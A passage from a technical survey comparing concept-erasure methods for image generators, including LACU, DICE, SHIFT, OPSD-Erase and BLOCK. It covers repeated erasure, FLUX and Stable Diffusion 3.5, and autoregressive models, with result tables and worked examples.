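With the target $(1, 0)$ and neighbour $(0.8, 0.6)$ from the UCE example, and $\beta = \gamma = 1$, removing the target's direction alone turns the neighbour into $(0, 0.6)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the original. Adding the overlap back gives about $(0.51, 0.98)$ and raises the similarity to 0.90. The target becomes $(0.64, 0.48)$, which points in exactly the neighbour's original direction.

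On this reading of the formula, the neighbours also act as anchors. That would fit what happened when Shi and colleagues erased "alpine sea holly", a spiky blue flower. The images still resembled it, but the classifier labelled them as other flowers, such as Mexican aster and clematis.

The main comparison is with GLoCE, an earlier method that limits its edits to the part of the image showing the target. In prompts that paired an erased celebrity with another one, the two methods did about equally well. Both almost always removed the target, and the other person stayed recognisable in about 95% of images. Shi and colleagues then erased two flowers and two dog breeds, one at a time, and measured accuracy on all the remaining classes in each dataset:

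| Method | Target still recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9% | 56% |
| RECE | 0% | 67% |
| GLoCE | 59% | 76% |
| NLCE | 7% | 80% |

By these averages, GLoCE preserved other classes almost as well as NLCE did but mostly failed to erase the target. Shi and colleagues instead present GLoCE's weakness as damage to neighbours. The target figures are rough, since each comes from only 25 images.

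When Shi and colleagues erased ten breeds or ten flowers together, NLCE preserved 92% of the other classes, more than after a single erasure, but about a quarter of the images generated for the erased classes still showed them. A gate probably explains the high preservation. With several targets, NLCE applies the edit for a target only if the prompt names that target or is close to it in embedding space. If the gate missed a description of a target, the model would run unedited. The closest test of this uses prompts found by Ring-A-Bell, as Shi and colleagues give no separate score for synonyms or ordinary descriptions.

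### Erasing again and again

A company that runs an image generator will receive removal requests over months or years, and each edit starts from a model that earlier edits have changed. George and colleagues also erased their ten targets one after another from the same model and averaged the results over five different orders. Most methods collapsed after three to five requests.

| Method | Related concepts kept after 1 | After 5 | After 10 | Unrelated concepts kept after 10 | Targets absent after 10 |
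|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 60% | 30% | 13% | 15% | 93% |
| UCE | 65% | 30% | 8% | 5% | 96% |
| MACE | 69% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 97% |
| AGE | 49% | 36% | 15% | 23% | 99% |
| Gradient projection | 68% | 69% | 61% | 71% | 83% |
| LACU | 84% | 80% | 72% | 87% | 90% |

The last column is misleading for the methods that collapsed, because a model that can hardly generate anything will also fail to generate the targets. Gradient projection, which was designed for repeated erasure, avoids the collapse but erases the targets less completely.

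George and colleagues attribute the collapse to three causes. A fixed anchor forces a larger change than most prompts need, and these changes add up. Nothing protects the target's neighbours, so they deteriorate first. And methods that do choose anchors or neighbours often rely on CLIP's text space, which doesn't reflect how earlier erasures have changed the model.

Their method, Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning (LACU), addresses all three with noise-prediction distance. For each request, a language model writes 100 prompts containing the target and ten replacements for each prompt. LACU picks the replacement $m(p)$ that the current model treats most like the original prompt $p$. The language model also lists related concepts, of which LACU keeps the ten closest and generates rehearsal prompts $r$ for them, mixed with random general ones. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three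 terms:

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(p) - \hat\epsilon(m(p))\|^2, \qquad \|\epsilon_\theta(r) - \hat\epsilon(r)\|^2, \qquad \|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2$$

The hat denotes the model after the previous request. The first term redirects the target concept, the second trains the model on concepts it should keep, and the third limits how much the weights change.

Choosing a replacement for each prompt matters when one name covers different things, as with the sliced apple and the Apple logo. A single anchor such as "orange" would suit the fruit but not the logo. LACU also chooses replacements again at every request, so a concept that once served as a replacement can later become a target.

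LACU and AGE handle synonyms differently. AGE's first term rewards distance from the target, while LACU always takes the closest replacement and relies on the language model to leave the target out of the list. One replacement for the sliced apple is "a sliced red fruit", which could easily be an apple. The targets were absent from 99% of images after one erasure, so this didn't cause obvious failures, but George and colleagues don't score synonyms or sub-types separately, so subtler failures could have gone unnoticed.

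Tests show that both the replacements and the rehearsal matter. With fixed anchors, LACU drew 88% of related concepts after one erasure but only 41% after ten. With the usual replacements but no rehearsal, it drew 39% after ten. AGE's collapse in the table also suggests that a well-chosen anchor isn't enough without protection for neighbours.

However, each request takes about an hour on three H100 graphics cards, while UCE's edit takes seconds. Styles remain harder to erase cleanly than objects or people because their features are more widely shared. George and colleagues point out that ten requests are few compared with the hundreds or thousands that a deployed model might need.

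## Erasure in transformer-based and few-step image models

Newer generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 differ from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in their network, text encoders and training task, and some versions make an image in four steps or fewer. UCE and ESD each depend on something that is different or missing in these models.

### UCE without cross-attention

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes the prompt and the image as one sequence of tokens. In its joint-attention layers, text and image tokens attend to each other. UCE relies on text embeddings that stay the same at every denoising step, but after the first joint-attention layer the text tokens contain information from the unfinished image, which changes at each step. Ziv and Sharif apply UCE and SPEED at the projection layers that pass the text encoders' output into the transformer,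 the only place where the text has not yet mixed with the image.

FLUX also processes the prompt with two text encoders. T5 supplies a vector for every token, and CLIP supplies one summary vector that adjusts the computation in every layer. Even so, *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* reports competitive erasure in FLUX after replacing only the CLIP encoder with an edited one. Another method that edits the text encoder had little effect when transferred in the same way.

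*EraseAnything++* (2026) argues that transferring ESD, UCE and MACE directly is infeasible without cross-attention layers, and that adapted versions remove concepts only partly. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) makes a similar argument about run-time methods such as Safe Latent Diffusion.

### ESD without ordinary guidance

The newer models predict a velocity instead of noise. If $x_0$ is a clean latent, $x_1$ is pure noise and $\sigma$ is the noise level, then

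$$z = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,x_1, \qquad v = x_1 - x_0$$

and the network learns to predict $v$ from $z$. ESD's loss keeps its form, with velocities in place of noise predictions. Because $x_1 = z + (1-\sigma)v$, a velocity can be converted into a noise prediction, and the two versions of the loss differ only by a factor of $(1-\sigma)^2$. The velocity version therefore gives relatively more weight to very noisy latents.

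The loss of ordinary guidance matters more. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still uses ordinary guidance. Its fast version, Turbo, is a distilled model, trained to reproduce a slower teacher model's results in a few steps. Turbo was trained on guided predictions, so the guidance is part of its weights. FLUX.1-schnell works the same way.

In the earlier ESD example, the teacher predicted 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.6 for "Van Gogh". At a guidance scale of 3.5, a student would learn to predict $0.2 + 3.5 \times 0.4 = 1.6$ for "Van Gogh". If it still predicted 0.2 for the empty prompt, ESD's target at $\eta = 1$ would be $0.2 - 1.4 = -1.2$, instead of the teacher's −0.2. The larger magnitude is harmless by itself, because an erased teacher that predicts −0.2 also gives $0.2 + 3.5 \times (-0.4) = -1.2$ once guidance is applied.

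The example fails because distillation doesn't train the student's empty-prompt prediction directly, so the difference between the two predictions may no longer point towards the concept. Ziv and Sharif compared this direction for "nudity" in fast and slow models, using noisy versions of real images. The cosine similarity was only 0.30 between Turbo and its teacher, and 0.07 between FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.1-dev, which may not be schnell's teacher because the teacher is undisclosed. When they distilled FLUX.1-dev with a lighter method, SCFM, the similarity was 0.64.

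Ziv and Sharif name built-in guidance as a main cause, but their evidence explains the direction's length better than its rotation. FLUX.1-dev takes the guidance scale as an input, and raising it from 1 to 3.5 made the direction 3.6 times as long but increased its similarity to schnell's direction only from 0.055 to 0.068.

Heavily distilled models are also more sensitive to changes in their weights. The same small change altered schnell's predictions about four times as much as dev's, and Turbo's about twice as much as its teacher's.

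### The older methods on newer models

Ziv and Sharif then erased nudity from five models, after searching for good settings for each method. The table gives the percentage of images generated from 1,000 explicit prompts in which NudeNet detected nudity. EraseAnything is a fine-tuning method designed for FLUX.

| Method | SD 3.5 Large | SD 3.5 Turbo | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX SCFM | FLUX.1-schnell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
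| Unedited model | 24.3 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.8 | 23.5 |
| ESD | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 17.9 |
| EraseAnything | 14.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 27.8 | 18.2 |

They conclude that few-step models are harder to erase from. But part of the gap exists before erasure, since both students with a known teacher already generate more nudity than their teachers. ESD reduced nudity by 66% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and by 53% in Turbo, but by similar amounts in FLUX.1-dev (78%) and its SCFM student (74%). UCE reduced nudity more in Turbo (30%) than in its teacher (24%), which fits the explanation based on guidance, because UCE doesn't use the guidance direction.

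DICE, Ziv and Sharif's own method, keeps ESD's loss but changes the latents it trains on. It generates a clean image of the target and adds noise at a level drawn uniformly between zero and the maximum, so that training doesn't concentrate on the noisiest latents. It also penalises attention to the target's tokens and any drift from the original few-step model. DICE lowered the three few-step models' rates to 3–5%, with little loss of image quality. A second detector still flagged 43% of Turbo's images, down from 66%.

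Results for the same method on the same model can differ greatly between papers. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested nudity erasure on FLUX.1-dev with 931 I2P prompts. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) reports counts of exposed body parts for all of I2P and takes its figures for older methods from the EraseAnything paper.

| Test on FLUX.1-dev | Unedited | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
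| Ziv and Sharif, share of images | 25.6% | 5.7% | 21.1% |
| Grebe and colleagues, share of images | 20.2% | 17.6% | 18.7% |
| Konovalova and colleagues, body parts detected | 605 | 506 | 173 |

ESD is much better than UCE in the first test, about equal in the second and much worse in the third. The tests differ in prompts and detector settings, but these differences alone are unlikely to reverse the ranking. The settings used to adapt each method to FLUX probably matter a great deal, so a poor score may reflect a poor adaptation.

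Grebe and colleagues also found that UCE's success depends on the kind of target. In FLUX.1-dev, it removed the cartoon characters Stitch and Son Goku from at least 99 of 100 images and left three other characters recognisable in 95%. But with simple prompts for nudity, 73% of images were still explicit, compared with 77% before erasure. Their own method, GEM, reduced this to 10%. It pulls the velocity for the target towards that of an anchor and pushes it away from the original. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) likewise found that UCE suppressed most objects in FLUX but left traces of churches and gas pumps.

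### Steering activations and training on rewards

SHIFT avoids the guidance problem by leaving the weights alone. Konovalova and colleagues write pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". They record the text tokens' activations after selected layers and average the differences to get a direction $v$ for each token position. During generation, SHIFT subtracts it:

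$$\tilde X = X - \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ depends on how similar the prompt's embedding is to the target's, and on whether a small classifier detects the concept in the activations. SHIFT makes a similar correction to CLIP's summary vector. A direction measured at the first denoising step works for all later steps.

On the full I2P benchmark, SHIFT cut the detections in FLUX.1-schnell from 612 to 105, while the best older method left 342. Directions measured on schnell also worked on FLUX.1-dev, where they left 156 detections, compared with 152 for directions measured on dev. When SHIFT removed Snoopy from schnell, the CLIP score for Mickey Mouse fell only from 26.7 to 25.5, and the scores for SpongeBob and Pikachu barely changed. SHIFT was less reliable for small details such as glasses, which still appeared in 52% of the images at the strongest setting tested, down from 93%.

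*FlowErase-RL* (2026) does change the weights, but it trains the model by scoring finished images instead of by matching predictions. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the target is nudity, images score higher if a detector classifies them as safe and if they match a version of the prompt without the nudity. Other training batches use unrelated prompts, and their images score higher for matching the prompt and staying close to reference images. The share of these batches rises when erasure is going well and falls when it is not.

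The researchers tested this on FLUX.1-schnell with 12 denoising steps. Detections on I2P fell from 602 to 53, while ESD reduced them to 419 and Differential Vector Erasure, which corrects velocities at run time, to 201. When they erased the ten Imagenette classes one at a time, the model kept 0.8% of its original accuracy on the erased class and 98% on the others. With five classes erased together, accuracy on the rest fell to 71%. Like other Imagenette tests, this one provides little evidence about how erasure affects concepts closely related to the target.

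### OPSD-Erase step by step

An error in one denoising step changes the latent that the next step receives. A method that trains only on the original model's latents may therefore never see the ones that the erased model produces. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, train on the erased model's own latents, which they call on-policy training. To replace "cat" with "dog", each round works as follows:

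1. The student, which starts as a copy of the original model, runs ten denoising steps from pure noise with a prompt such as "a photo of a cat". The program saves every latent along the way.
2. At each saved latent, a frozen copy of the original model computes the step it would take for "a photo of a dog".
3. The student computes its own step from the same latent, still with the cat prompt.
4. The optimiser adjusts small add-on matrices to bring the student's steps closer to the frozen model's.

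The same rounds include prompts without cats. For these, both models get the same prompt, so training preserves the student's existing behaviour.

In a model that predicts velocities, each step adds the velocity times the change in noise level to the latent. Suppose one number in the latent is 1.0 and the noise level falls by 0.1. If the student predicts a velocity of 0.6 for "cat", the number becomes 0.94. If the frozen model predicts 0.2 for "dog", it becomes 0.98. The loss is half the squared gap, $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.04)^2 = 0.0008$. After the update, the student's step might give 0.96, and in the next round the frozen model would provide a new target from there.

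Zheng and colleagues measured this gap throughout generation on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and it stayed smaller for OPSD-Erase than for UCE, SPM and Concept Ablation. They left out ESD. ESD already trains on latents that its student generates, so on-policy latents alone can't explain an advantage over it. OPSD-Erase also gives the model a specific replacement for the erased concept, trains on every step and protects other prompts.

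DICE is designed to avoid on-policy latents. When Ziv and Sharif used them in DICE, nudity fell further in two of the three few-step models, but image quality dropped in all three. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Zheng and colleagues, who did not test few-step models.

Besides Stable Diffusion 1.4, they used Z-Image, a newer velocity-based generator, run with 40 steps. After erasing "cat", they prompted it first in the style of the training prompts, then with different vocabulary and sentence structure, half in English and half in Chinese. The table gives the percentage of images in which a vision-language model still detected a cat.

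| Method on Z-Image | Familiar wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100 | 100 |
| Adapted ESD | 14 | 52 |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 20 | 16 |
| OPSD-Erase | 0 | 0.5 |

Like the original ESD on older models, the adapted version depends heavily on prompt wording. OPSD-Erase was trained on 1,000 prompts for each target, which may explain part of its lead. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Concept Ablation matched OPSD-Erase on new wording, at 1%.

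OPSD-Erase also removed ten objects from Z-Image at once, and none of them was detected in its images. The model's score on GenEval, which tests objects and their relations, fell from 61.2 to 60.1, while adapted ESD lowered it to 15.2. But Zheng and colleagues did not check whether erasing cats harmed the model's images of tigers or lynxes.

### Autoregressive generators

Some newer generators are autoregressive. They build an image from discrete tokens instead of removing noise, and they predict each token from the earlier ones, so mistakes can accumulate. Infinity, a widely tested example, first predicts a coarse version of the whole image and then progressively finer ones.

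*Obliviate* (2026) applies ESD's reversed guidance to the scores that an autoregressive image model gives each possible next token. Applying it directly ruined the images well before it removed the target, Coca-Cola, because the predictions with and without the prompt were based on different earlier tokens. Using the same earlier tokens for both made training stable. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) also reports that simple fine-tuning causes severe accumulated errors.

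*Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) introduced S-VARE, an early erasure method for these models. *SACE* (2026) found S-VARE's erasure incomplete and argues that training should focus on the coarsest scale, where the model determines most of the image's meaning.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) applies one method, BLOCK, to both diffusion and autoregressive models. BLOCK replaces the layer between the text encoder and the generator with a wider one that behaves the same but activates only 32 features per token. To erase "Van Gogh", it finds the features that his name activates and rewrites their outputs so that together they produce the output for an empty token.

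Kumar and colleagues report how often the erased style was absent. The unedited FLUX model often failed to draw the requested style too, so UCE's score of 67% on FLUX makes it look more successful than it was. The next table converts their averages for ten styles into the percentage of images that still showed the style.

| Model | Unedited | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 62 | 38 | 30 |
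| FLUX.1-dev | 32 | 33 | 11 |
| Infinity-2B | 39 | 31 | 13 |
| Infinity-8B | 63 | 23 | 15 |

By this measure, UCE removed nothing from FLUX. BLOCK did better on all four models, though on Stable Diffusion 3.5 UCE removed more objects (84% against 68%) and preserved fewer of the others (82% against 93%). Kumar and colleagues say BLOCK persists even when a user has the weights, but if the model's original weights are public, a user could put the old layer back.

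### Which findings about reach carry over

On FLUX, ESD again harmed related concepts far more than unrelated ones. It also left some content that indirect prompts could still produce. In the FLUX.1-schnell tests in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, prompts that suggested a dog without naming it produced one in 26.5% of images from the unedited model and 8.5% after ESD. This drop of about two thirds is similar to ESD's average on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Grebe and colleagues' results for characters and nudity again show a difference between narrow and broad targets.

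Other findings remain untested on these models. Saha and colleagues tested sub-types, attribute combinations and attribute leakage only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. The link between overlap and damage also remains open for FLUX. For few-step models, Ziv and Sharif tested only nudity and violence, and measured preservation by general image quality. Grebe and colleagues call for tests with harmless prompts close to the target, such as a surfer at the beach after nudity has been erased, to check whether the model still draws suitable clothing.
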